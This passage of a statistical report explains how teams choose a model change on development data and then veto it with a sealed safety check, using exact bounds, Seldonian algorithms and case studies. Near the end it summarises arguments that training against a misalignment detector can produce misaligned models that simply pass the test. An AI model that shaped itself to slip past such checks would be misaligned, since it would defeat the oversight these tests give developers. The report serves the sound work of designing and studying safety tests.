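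Raj's test required a confidence bound to lie within the limit on all three benchmarks, so some failures at one point may come from too little data rather than real damage. Raj never selected another strength after a failure. These results give the company a good reason to set the screening limit at 4% when the final limit is 5%.

### RAEGL: choosing on one period, deciding on the next

In *RAEGL*, Guo (2026) applies a staged rule to forecasts for countries. The incumbent is a global model that ignores country groups, such as region or income level. A candidate adds a correction based on the country's group. Such a correction can fit a few years well and then stop working, so Guo divides the data by time. The main experiment predicts yearly changes in energy intensity, the energy a country uses per unit of economic output.

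| Split | Years | What Guo does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2001–2012 | Fits the global model and every correction |
| Selection | 2013–2014 | Chooses one correction |
| Calibration | 2015–2016 | Decides whether to deploy it |
| Evaluation | 2017–2021 | Measures how the decision turned out |

The candidates were corrections by region, by income group and by both together, each with several strengths of a penalty that shrinks the correction. Guo measures the gain as

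Δ = RMSE(global model) − RMSE(corrected model),

where RMSE, the root mean squared error, gives the typical size of a forecast error. A positive gain means that the correction helps. The region correction had the largest gain on the selection years. Guo then deploys the chosen correction only if it meets four conditions:

1. It improved the forecasts in the selection years.
2. A permutation test on the whole procedure gives a p-value of at most 0.05.
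3. Its gain in the calibration years reaches a practical minimum, which Guo had set at 0.0003.
4. It improved the forecasts in every calibration year separately.

If any condition fails, the system returns the global model's forecasts unchanged. Guo does not try the second-best correction.

The permutation test asks how large a gain the procedure would find if a country's group carried no useful information. Guo shuffles the group labels among the countries within each year, which breaks any link between a label and the forecast error. On the shuffled data, the procedure fits every correction again, selects the best one again and measures its gain on the calibration years. Guo repeats this 1,000 times. If Z₀ is the real gain and Z_q the gain from shuffle q, then

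p = (1 + number of shuffles with Z_q ≥ Z₀) / 1001.

Forty-eight shuffles did at least as well as the real labels, which gives p = 0.04895. Two more would have failed the condition.

Repeating the search matters because a procedure that tries many corrections will often find one that seems to help, even with meaningless labels. If Guo had shuffled the labels but tested only the region correction, the comparison would not have accounted for the advantage of choosing among many corrections. Here the separate calibration years already remove much of that bias, so repeating the search is mainly an extra precaution. It is essential when the same data are used for both the search and the test.

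A country normally stays in the same region from year to year, but shuffling within each year can move it between regions. The shuffled data therefore lack this persistence, and the p-value is valid only for the kind of randomness that the shuffling creates.

The region correction passed two of the four conditions.

| Condition | Required | Observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection gain | above 0 | 0.000163 | Pass |
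| Permutation test | p at most 0.05 | 0.04895 | Pass |
| Calibration gain | at least 0.0003 | 0.000119 | Fail |
| Gain in the worst calibration year | above 0 | −0.000104 | Fail |

Guo withheld the correction, and doing so turned out to be a small mistake. In the evaluation years, the correction would have reduced the error from 0.055576 to 0.055483, or by less than 0.2%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction includes zero. It would have improved the forecasts for 105 countries and worsened them for 94.

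The other case shows why a team might accept such losses. Guo reconstructed an earlier forecasting task on the growth of carbon emissions, using 2013–2016 for validation and 2017–2020 for evaluation. A correction based on four clusters of countries reduced the validation error by 0.0115. A team that deployed it because it won on the validation data would have raised the error in the evaluation years by 0.0960, from 11.0648 to 11.1608.

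Guo credits the return to the global model with avoiding this harm, but the written margin alone would not have prevented it, because the cluster correction had cleared this task's minimum gain of 0.0100. The margin did block a gentler correction, which had gained only 0.0017 on the validation data and would later have raised the error by 0.0239. The task had no separate calibration years, so nobody can tell whether all four conditions together would have stopped the cluster correction.

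In four earlier runs on the energy data with different cut-off years, deploying the validation winner did harm once. An earlier version of the full rule kept the global model all four times, which avoided that harm but missed three small improvements, the largest being 0.000241. The rule is clearly conservative, and the value of that depends on how often a correction fails as badly as the cluster correction did. Two datasets about countries are not enough to determine how often that happens.

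### What smaller searches leave out

Three other studies from 2026 use shorter versions of the staged rule.

| What the researchers chose | Candidates | Harm screen in development | How they settled close results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty for compressing a model's memory | 3 | None | Within 0.5 points, the smaller penalty |
| Steering strength for each persona vector | 8 | None | The most frequent winner across five tuning runs |
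| Evidence needed for a private exception | 16 | Two 5% error limits | Within 0.25 points, the strictest setting |

The first study concerns the KV cache, the memory in which a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens while it writes. In *Minimal-Intervention KV Retention via Set-Conditioned Diversity*, Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026) keep a compressed cache varied by penalising tokens that resemble ones already kept. They tried penalties of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on 201 mathematics problems, with two models and two cache sizes. The average changes in accuracy were +0.75, −0.50 and +0.43 percentage points. The gap between the first and third is only about three answers in 800, so it was useful to have the preference for the smaller penalty written down, although 0.5 also had the highest average.

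They then tested the penalty of 0.5 on the other 299 problems. Accuracy rose by 4.79 points in one combination of model and cache size and by 2.23 in another, and both gains were significant after correction for four comparisons. The other two changes, +1.56 and −0.22, were not significant.

Two flaws weaken this confirmation. The written rule for success ruled out significant harm in only one of the two models. Sun and colleagues call this an oversight and report no significant harm in either model. They had also tested the penalty of 1.0 on the confirmation problems in the earlier experiment that led to the study. They chose 0.5 over the other two penalties using only the development problems, but using a penalty at all had already shown promise on the confirmation problems.

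In the persona-vector study, Kelkar and colleagues chose for each vector the strength that moved sycophancy furthest from the average effect of ten random vectors, in the direction they had predicted. They acknowledge that their tuning and test questions overlapped, but a more visible problem was that they flagged settings that broke the model without excluding them from the selection. As a result, the rule fixed the "Pacifist" vector for Qwen at its maximum strength, and the steered model answered all 16 factual questions with repetitive loops. The rule also required a nonzero strength, so even a vector that did nothing useful received one.

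*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* has the most complete rule of the three. Each of its gate's sixteen settings combined one of four choices for a p-value limit, including no limit, with one of four values for how many more records an exception must correct than it breaks. Because each participant searches for an exception and tests it on the same records, the gate has to repeat the search on 199 generated sets of records in which the shared rule is right apart from random errors. It then counts how often the best exception in a set gives an improvement as large as the real one.

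The selected setting required an exception to correct at least one more record than it broke, with a p-value of at most 0.2. When the shared rule was right, and any exception was therefore a mistake, this setting allowed one 3.9% of the time on the development data. On fresh data, the rate was 4.3% overall but 6.2%, above the 5% limit, for participants with 100 records. According to the study, the development figure was biased low because it was used to choose the setting. Choosing the strictest of the nearly best settings reduced this risk but did not remove it.

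The screen also covered only the errors the researchers had written into it. In a separate test, they shuffled the outcomes in each participant's records, and the gate let an exception through in 76% of cases. They had set 10% as the acceptable rate, but this limit was not one of the two they used to choose the setting.

### When the development measure is a poor guide

A team can keep its data separate and still choose badly if its development measure does not track what it cares about. Raj selected steering strengths with multiple-choice questions and later had another model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4. The measure worked for sycophancy. The average rating was 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered toward it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. A team trying to reduce hallucination could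 have followed the staged rule exactly and made the model's free-form answers worse.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* tests this problem directly, using image classifiers that must work in an unfamiliar domain, such as photographs from a new camera location. The usual method, pooled validation, tests each setting on held-out images from the familiar domains. Another method trains on all but one of the familiar domains and tests on the one left out, which seems closer to the real task.

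The researchers' staged rule used both. From 64 settings, it kept the 16 with the best pooled validation accuracy. For each of these it calculated

score = average accuracy on the left-out domains − standard deviation across those domains,

averaged over three training runs. The setting with the highest score won, so the rule favoured settings that did well on every familiar domain rather than very well on some. The researchers then tested the frozen rule on the two untouched image collections, one from wildlife cameras and one of car interiors.

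On average, the rule's choices were 0.097 percentage points more accurate than those of pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. They were more accurate on 5 of the 14 tasks and less accurate on 9. The largest gain was 2.7 points and the largest loss was 4.3. The extra stage brought no reliable benefit, but the interval is wide enough that either method could have a modest advantage.

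The rule worked as designed on the familiar domains. Its choice scored higher there than pooled validation's in all 14 tasks, but it was more accurate in the new domain in only 5. Differences among the familiar domains may be of little use for predicting how a new one will differ. Leaving out a domain also means training on less varied data than the final model will use. In 11 of the 14 tasks, changing the random seed of the final training run changed which of the two choices was better.

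A measure can also correlate well with accuracy across all settings and still misrank the best ones. In one of the two collections used to design the rule, the score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the new domain across all 64 settings, slightly above the 0.94 for pooled validation. In the other, the figures were 0.52 and 0.81. Even a high correlation may mostly reflect how well a measure separates bad settings from good ones, while a selection rule has to rank the few best correctly. The rule won five tasks and lost three when its choice ranked between second and eighth in pooled validation, and it lost all six when its choice ranked between ninth and sixteenth.

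That pattern suggests a shorter list of eight, but it came from the confirmation results, so those results could not also test it. The researchers then made an exploratory comparison of pooled validation with nine alternatives, including a shortlist of eight. None of the alternatives met their criteria for another confirmation study, and they kept pooled validation.

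## How does one safety check work as a veto?

The staged rule has selected one steering strength. Before testing it on the 300 safety prompts, the team must write down which results count as a pass. The limit is 5% harmful answers, but the rate measured on a sample can be higher or lower than the chatbot's true rate. If the team only compared the measured rate with 5%, a candidate with a true rate of 6% would pass 28% of the time.

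### The burden of proof

One common rule is to adopt a change if the test finds "no significant harm". Sun and colleagues used such a rule in their study of memory compression. Under this rule, the company would reject the candidate only if it gave surprisingly many harmful answers for a chatbot whose true rate was 5%. With 300 prompts and the usual 5% significance level, rejection takes at least 22 harmful answers, so a candidate with 21, or 7%, still passes.

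A rule that rejects a candidate only if its rate of harmful answers is significantly above 5% becomes easier to pass as the test gets smaller. A candidate that gives harmful answers to 10% of requests passes about 5% of the time with 300 prompts, but 87% of the time with 20, because even three harmful answers in 20 are not significantly more than 5%. The rule therefore gives a team that wants to release its chatbot an incentive to test as little as possible.

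The company can instead require evidence that the candidate is within the limit. It then calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the result, and passes the candidate only if this bound is at most 5%. With 20 prompts, no candidate can pass, because even a perfect score gives a bound of 13.9%.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the music service Spotify's rule for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. The rule includes a "deterioration" test, which blocks a change if a metric has become significantly worse. It also includes a "guardrail" test, the form a safety veto needs, which allows the change only if the data show that the metric has not fallen by more than a set margin.

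### The exact bound

Suppose that each of n prompts independently draws a harmful answer with probability p. The chance of k or fewer harmful answers is then

P(X ≤ k | n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934, is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Any higher rate would produce so few harmful answers less than 5% of the time. (If every answer is harmful, the bound is 1.) Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not an approximation.

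The bound is 4.8% for 8 harmful answers in 300 and 5.2% for 9. The company can therefore write its pass mark as "at most 8 harmful answers in 300", which anyone can check by counting. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a study of when to certify automated clinical decisions, also expresses its harm tests as a maximum count. A test with no relevant cases to count cannot be passed.

A candidate with 9 harmful answers has a measured rate of only 3%, but the company still rejects it. The veto means only that the team has not shown the candidate to be within the limit. A lower confidence bound can help show whether the candidate is over it. With 22 or more harmful answers, the lower bound is also above 5%, so the candidate is very probably too harmful, while anything from 9 to 21 is inconclusive. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which tests software that checks a small language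 model's output before releasing it, uses both bounds in a sealed decision rule with three possible outcomes. Under the strict rule, the company keeps the incumbent in both cases, but the lower bound may help it decide whether to look for a safer candidate or run a larger test.

### False passes, false vetoes and sample size

A *false pass* is when the company accepts a candidate whose true rate is above the limit, and a *false veto* is when it rejects one whose true rate is within the limit. The table shows how often candidates pass at 95% confidence.

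| Safety prompts | Harmful answers allowed | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 40% | 19% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 8 | 85% | 45% | 3.4% |
| 600 | 20 | 99% | 73% | 3.2% |

The last column shows the highest chance of a false pass, because candidates with a harmful-answer rate above 5% pass even less often. A candidate with a 6% rate passes the 300-prompt check 0.6% of the time. The chances in the column are below 5% because the team can only allow a whole number of harmful answers, and allowing a ninth in 300 would raise the chance to 6.5%.

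More prompts barely change the last column but greatly reduce false vetoes. With 300 prompts, the company will reject a candidate with a true rate of 3% more often than not, even though that rate is well within the limit. To pass such a candidate nine times in ten, the company would need roughly 900 prompts. It could instead loosen the pass mark to allow 12 harmful answers in 300. The same candidate would then pass 88% of the time, but a candidate with a true rate of 5% would pass 26% of the time.

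A passing test needs at least 59 prompts, and at that size every answer must be harmless. This minimum grows quickly for rarer harms. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 prompts with no harmful answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in the lower bound, which stays at zero when a sample contains no harmful answers, as often happens when harm is real but rare.

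### Seldonian algorithms

Some learning algorithms run a veto of this kind themselves. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call them Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerated error probability δ. An algorithm a, which turns a dataset D into a solution a(D), must then satisfy

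Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the company, g would be a candidate's true rate of harmful answers minus 0.05. A given candidate is either within the limit or not, so the probability is over the data that could have been drawn. If the company repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, it would end up with an unsafe candidate in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

The basic algorithm has four steps:

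1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Using only the candidate data, choose the solution with the best performance among those likely to pass the coming safety test.
3. Using only the safety data, calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that solution.
4. Return the solution if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

When the algorithm finds no solution, users can keep any system already in place. Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the definition, so a good one must also find solutions reasonably often.

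### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

The company's staged rule did not include a prediction like the one in step 2. Its screening limit was 4%, but a strength with a true rate of 4% would pass the final check only 15% of the time.

A tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, shows how to make the prediction. For each solution, the algorithm calculates

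predicted bound = m + 2 · t · s / √n,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of g on the candidate data, n is the size of the safety data, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. The final test uses the same formula on the safety data, without the factor of 2. The tutorial calls that factor a hack. It allows for the winner's curse. In the code in UMass' *Candidate Selection*, a solution that should fail the test gets a score of −100,000 minus the amount by which it exceeds the limits, which steers the search back toward solutions that should pass.

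In the flattery example, the staged rule chooses strength 7, which gives 3% harmful answers and reduces flattery by 11 points. Strength 7 has a predicted bound of 6.3%, so a Seldonian algorithm would reject it at this stage. Strength 6, with 2% harmful answers and a reduction of 6 points, has a predicted bound of 4.7% and would go forward. If the true rates match the development rates, strength 7 passes the exact check 45% of the time and strength 6 passes 85% of the time. Counting a veto as zero, the expected reduction in flattery is 5.0 points for strength 7 and 5.1 for strength 6, so strength 7's higher chance of a veto almost exactly offsets its larger benefit.

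### Which bound to use

Thomas and colleagues use two other bounds. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known range. For harm scored as 0 or 1, it adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate. With 300 prompts and δ = 0.05, that is 7.1 percentage points, so no candidate could pass a 5% limit. The company would need 600 prompts to pass a candidate that gave no harmful answers, compared with 59 under the exact bound.

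The other option, Student's t-test, needs less data but assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". The approximation is poor for rare yes-or-no harms. With 300 prompts, the t-test would allow up to 9 harmful answers, and a candidate with a true harm rate of 5% would pass 6.5% of the time. The problem is worse in small samples. If ten prompts draw no harmful answers, the standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero, so a candidate with a true harm rate of 10% would pass 35% of the time. The exact bound avoids this error, so it is better for counts of harmful answers. The t-test suits continuous scores in samples large enough for the average to be roughly normally distributed.

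### Why the search cannot weaken the guarantee

According to the tutorial, the guarantee holds however the algorithm finds its candidate, as long as it does not use the safety data. To prove this, let r(c) be the true rate of harmful answers for candidate c, L the limit and k the pass mark. The team has set k so that P(X ≤ k | n, L) ≤ α.

1. The team picks a candidate C using only development data. Suppose that it picks c. The safety prompts are independent of the development data, so the fact that c won reveals nothing about how it will do on them. The number of harmful answers therefore still follows a binomial distribution with rate r(c).
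2. If r(c) is above L, then P(c passes | C = c) = P(X ≤ k | n, r(c)) ≤ P(X ≤ k | n, L) ≤ α.
3. This holds for every unsafe candidate the team might have picked. Averaging over them gives P(C is unsafe and passes) ≤ α · P(C is unsafe) ≤ α.

The proof holds regardless of how many candidates the team tried or why it preferred one. The team may have let the development data guide every analysis choice and believed an inflated score. These mistakes can make the team more likely to choose an unsafe candidate, but they cannot make an unsafe candidate more likely to pass the safety check.

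If the team uses the safety data to choose the candidate, step 1 fails because the winner's count is the lowest of several, not a single binomial draw. Thomas and colleagues show that the error probability can then rise to δ times the number of possible solutions, capped at 1. With ten steering strengths and δ = 0.05, it can reach 50%.

The guarantee limits how often unsafe candidates pass, but not the share of adopted candidates that are unsafe, which also depends on what teams submit. Suppose nine in ten submitted candidates have a true rate just above 5% and the rest have a true rate of 2%. About 3.4% of the first group and 85% of the second will pass, so roughly a quarter of the adopted candidates will be unsafe. Screening during development therefore still matters, even though the proof does not depend on it.

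*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares Seldonian guarantees with those of conformal methods, another family of statistical techniques for limiting risk. It finds that neither is better in every respect, but that high-probability bounds, such as the Seldonian ones, are more conservative and protect better against the worst outcomes.

### How the algorithms behave in practice

UMass' *Plotting* tests a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on artificial data. The algorithm fits a line whose mean squared error must lie between 1.25 and 2.0, with a tolerated error probability of 0.1 for each limit. The experiment runs 1,000 trials at each dataset size, from 32 to 65,536 points. With little data, the algorithm returns no solution. As the data grow, it returns a solution more often, levelling off at around 80% of trials. It violates a limit in at most 0.5% of trials, far below the permitted 10%. The cautious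 prediction in step 2 probably explains much of this gap, because it keeps most candidates away from the limits.

Thomas and colleagues also used real data from 43,303 Brazilian students to predict each student's university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overpredicted the men's grades and underpredicted the women's. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability. In a related task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, they tested five definitions of fairness. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, while the Seldonian algorithms enforced all five.

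In simulations of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed doses that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment after one to five months of data. But this algorithm tested every possible solution and then selected one that passed, so these results are not evidence for the single-candidate version. Thomas and colleagues leave open the question of when each design works better.

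### How to divide the data

Each example can be used either to choose a better candidate or to test it. In their regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data to select a candidate and 80% for the safety test. They do not prove that this split is best, and they ask whether an algorithm could instead decide step by step how many examples to move from one set to the other.

The company divided its 600 prompts equally between development and the check. A 20/80 division would give it 120 prompts for development and 480 for the check, which would allow 15 harmful answers. A candidate with a true harm rate of 3% would pass 63% of the time instead of 45%. But the standard error of its measured harm during development would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, and the flattery scores would also be less precise. The company would be more likely to pick the wrong strength and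 less likely to reject a good one.

The best way to divide prompts between development and the final check depends on how hard the choice is. With ten similar strengths, a small development set may be enough to find a reasonable one, so most of the prompts should go to the check. A team that trains a model on its development data may need far more prompts for development. It should still work out the smallest check that a good candidate would usually pass and set those prompts aside first.

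### HC-RLHF: a safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian scheme to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on a common form of training in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. HC-RLHF uses two such scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

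The language model then learns to maximise its reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost within a limit. The estimate is the measured average plus a margin, which combines four times the statistical uncertainty in a training batch with twice the uncertainty expected in the safety test. After training, the method runs the model on separate safety prompts and calculates a t-test bound on its average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

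Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and compared HC-RLHF with an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which limits average cost during training but has no final test. They set δ at 0.1.

One experiment measured how often HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model by running it 30 times on the smallest model, each time resampling 1,000 training examples. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none proved unsafe on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just inside the permitted 10%. The runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The experiment also didn't show the veto in use, because the test rejected no candidates.

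A second experiment used five increasingly strict cost limits, from 0 to −12, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits and missed the two strictest, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each result comes from a single training run.

HC-RLHF did not appear to sacrifice helpfulness. A judge model compared its answers with Safe RLHF's on 100 new prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the judge rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF more helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF more harmless on 29, and the rest were ties. These gains must come from training, since a safety test cannot improve the model. The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, and it holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

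### SafeRestore: one pass in five runs

In a second application, the veto rejects candidates. *SafeRestore* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies factory inspection, where software often sharpens or smooths an image before a detector looks for defects. This can hide a real defect or make the detector report one on a clean surface. For each image, the system chooses the raw version or one of five restored ones, and a gate either uses the result automatically or sends the image to a person. If the system fails its safety check, every image goes to a person.

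They measure two harms:

- Evidence loss occurs when the detector finds less than 25% of the marked defect pixels. Yang and Wang count this only among images with defects, because clean images would otherwise dilute the rate.
- Excess activation occurs when the detector flags more than 0.2% of the clean pixels. They count this among all the images that the gate accepts.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) separates its data in a similar way, counting missed attacks only among malicious prompts.

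Each rate must be at most 15%. Yang and Wang set the gate using about 30% of their 461 images. They chose the gate that accepted the most images while keeping both measured rates at or below 7.5%, half the limit. The gate also had to accept at least 15 images with defects. They then froze it and used the other 70% of the images to check it, calculating exact 95% upper bounds on both rates.

They repeated this after training the detector and the restoration model with five random seeds. In two runs, no gate met the requirements, so there was nothing to check. The table shows the other three.

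| Run | Evidence loss | Upper bound | Excess activation | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 of 169 | 16.7% | 21 of 182 | 16.2% | Fails both |
| 4 | 14 of 158 | 13.5% | 12 of 169 | 11.3% | Passes |
| 5 | 1 of 123 | 3.8% | 15 of 133 | 16.8% | Fails one |

In run 4, the measured rate of evidence loss was 8.9%. If the true rate were 13.5%, a sample of 158 images would contain 14 or fewer losses only 5% of the time, so 13.5% is the upper bound. The measured rate of excess activation was 7.1%, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 11.3%. Both bounds are below the 15% limit, so the system passes. Every measured rate in the table is below 12%, so all three runs would have passed if Yang and Wang had compared the measured rates with the limit.

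The error rates were also measured on 446 further images. Run 4 had 11.3% evidence loss and 3.7% excess activation, consistent with its pass. In run 5, excess activation was only 3.2% (7 of 217 accepted images), so its veto was probably false. Run 3 had 11.1% evidence loss and 11.7% excess activation, which also suggests a false veto, though less clearly.

The simplest alternative, which always used bicubic interpolation (a standard way of enlarging images), did better, passing in three of the five runs. Yang and Wang suggest testing a simple system in a new study with fresh data rather than adopting whichever version passed, because their guarantee covers only a system chosen before its check.

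The researchers had also kept three types of defect, 67 images in total, out of the whole study. In run 4, the gate accepted 46.3% of these images, and evidence loss among those accepted was 90.3%, compared with 81.1% in run 3 and 81.8% in run 5. The 13.5% bound had been correct for the kinds of image in the check, but it provided no protection for these three types.

Yang and Wang could not run a meaningful check on a second public dataset because it left only 13 defect images for the final test. Even with no evidence loss in those images, the upper bound on the loss rate would have been 20.6%. They needed at least 19 images to get it below 15%.

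### Several safety measures at once

The company may also want limits on privacy leaks and bad medical advice. Researchers who run several tests usually make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. A veto does not need this correction if a candidate must pass every check.

Suppose a candidate exceeds the limit on privacy leaks. It will pass the privacy check at most 5% of the time. To be adopted, it must also pass every other check, which can't raise its chance of adoption above 5%. The same is true whichever limit it exceeds, so the probability of a false pass stays within 5% however many checks there are. Schultzberg and colleagues prove this for guardrail metrics in A/B tests. The checks don't have to be independent.

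The result would be different if passing any one check were enough. Spotify's rule works this way for success metrics, since a product change needs a significant improvement in only one of them. Each metric adds another chance of a false positive, so Schultzberg and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of success metrics, but they don't divide it for the guardrails.

Yang and Wang allow a 10% chance of a false pass and split it into 5% for each harm. Their proof adds the two error probabilities, which is valid but stricter than necessary. Because both checks must pass, their procedure keeps the chance of a false pass within 5%. The split is useful if readers want to rely on both upper bounds being correct at the same time. It did not change the decisions here. When Yang and Wang recalculated the bounds at the full 10% level, run 3 still failed, with bounds of 15.7% and 15.2%,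 and run 5 still failed, with a bound of 15.6%.

False vetoes accumulate when a candidate must pass several checks. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the tolerated rate of false vetoes among the checks. With ten guardrails and an overall pass rate of 80%, a good candidate needs a 98% chance of passing each one.

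The company therefore needs more prompts for each harm when it checks for more harms. A candidate with a true rate of 2% on each harm would pass three independent 300-prompt checks 61% of the time, but ten such checks only about 20% of the time. With 600 prompts for each harm, it would pass all ten about 90% of the time. Fewer good candidates fail if the harms tend to occur on the same prompts, but the company can't count on that when it plans the test.

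## Why not try the next candidate after a veto?

The strict rule forbids trying another candidate after a veto because every extra attempt gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck. If strength 7 gives 9 harmful answers on the 300 safety prompts, one more than allowed, the company cannot run strength 6 on the same prompts, though that would be the obvious next step. A false veto can therefore make the company lose a good chatbot.

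At the company's pass mark of 8, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 5% passes 3.4% of the time. Suppose the team has ten such candidates and tests them in turn until one passes. If the checks are independent, the chance that one of them passes is

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 29%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one error in N tests, each with error probability δ, as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. Candidates exactly at the limit are the worst case. Ten candidates with a true rate of 6% would produce a pass only about 6% of the time.

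Checks on the same 300 prompts are not independent. For these the team can use the union bound, which holds however the checks depend on each other:

P(at least one unsafe candidate passes) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N,

where αᵢ is the highest chance that candidate i passes if it is unsafe. For ten candidates the bound is 34%. If neighbouring steering strengths fail on nearly the same prompts, they will pass or fail together and the true figure may be close to 3.4%. The team rarely knows how strong this dependence is, so it has to plan for the bound.

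### Retries with fresh prompts

Retries look best when the team can afford 300 new prompts for every attempt. Suppose it draws each candidate from a pool in which some have a true rate of 2% and the rest have a rate just above 5%. The safe ones pass 85% of the time and the unsafe ones 3.4%. If s is the share of safe candidates, a single attempt adopts an unsafe one with probability 0.034(1 − s). A team that keeps drawing until something passes adopts an unsafe one with probability

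0.034(1 − s) / [0.034(1 − s) + 0.85s].

| Safe candidates in the pool | Attempts | Adopts a safe one | Adopts an unsafe one | Keeps the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | One | 68% | 0.7% | 31% |
| 80% | Unlimited | 99% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 5% | One | 4% | 3.2% | 93% |
| 5% | Unlimited | 57% | 43% | 0% |

With the good pool, banning retries leaves the company with its flattering chatbot almost a third of the time and lowers the risk of an unsafe one by only 0.3 points. Unlimited retries are dangerous, however, with the poor pool.

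However, a candidate from the poor pool that passes the check is unsafe 43% of the time, even on the first attempt. Allowing only one attempt looks safe mainly because the candidate usually fails and the company keeps the incumbent. A company that would refuse a 43% risk should therefore not adopt a candidate from this pool just because it passed once. It needs better candidates or a stricter check.

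Matt MacDermott applies the same reasoning to AI alignment in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025). He imagines developers with a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what the developers intended. They have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they discard each model that fails and train a new one with another random idea, Bayes' rule gives a 50% probability that the first model to pass is aligned. If they instead train the model to pass the test, his intuition is that training would leave the probability at about 10%, because in his example a tiny change is enough to turn a misaligned model that fails into one that passes.

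MacDermott concedes that discarding models achieves little when good ones are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, the first model to pass has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

One commenter objected that the ideas do not each have an independent 10% chance of working, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a longer reply, adds that each failure should therefore lower the developers' estimate of how good their remaining ideas are.

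The effect can be large. Suppose the company thinks it is equally likely to have the good pool or the poor one.

| Vetoes so far | Chance that the pool is the poor one | Chance that a pass on the next attempt is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 11% |
| 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 3 | 96% | 32% |

A pass after three vetoes deserves much less trust than a pass on the first attempt, even though the check is the same and uses new prompts each time.

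The longer reply also disputes MacDermott's preference for keeping the test out of training. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how much likelier aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test can reduce the second factor and still be better overall if it increases the first enough. In MacDermott's example, training that made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models above 50% would be better than discarding failures. Which approach is better therefore depends on how training changes the models, and the example assumes that effect without establishing it.

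All these calculations assume that the company draws a new candidate from the pool after each veto. If the team makes a trivial change to a vetoed candidate and resubmits it on new prompts, it is testing the same chatbot twice. Ten such attempts would give a chatbot at the 5% limit a 29% chance of passing.

### What a veto reveals

When new prompts are too expensive, the team has to reuse the old ones, and the risk then depends on what the team learns from each veto. In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) analyze this for software that automatically tests every new version of a model.

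Suppose the team learns only that a candidate failed, and stops at the first pass. It reaches a third attempt only after two failures, so it could have named its third candidate before the first check. The same holds for every attempt. Even if each veto influences the next choice, the team is working through a sequence of at most H candidates fixed in advance, so it can apply the union bound and run each check at error level α/H. The team may still use new development data between attempts, because those data are independent of the safety prompts.

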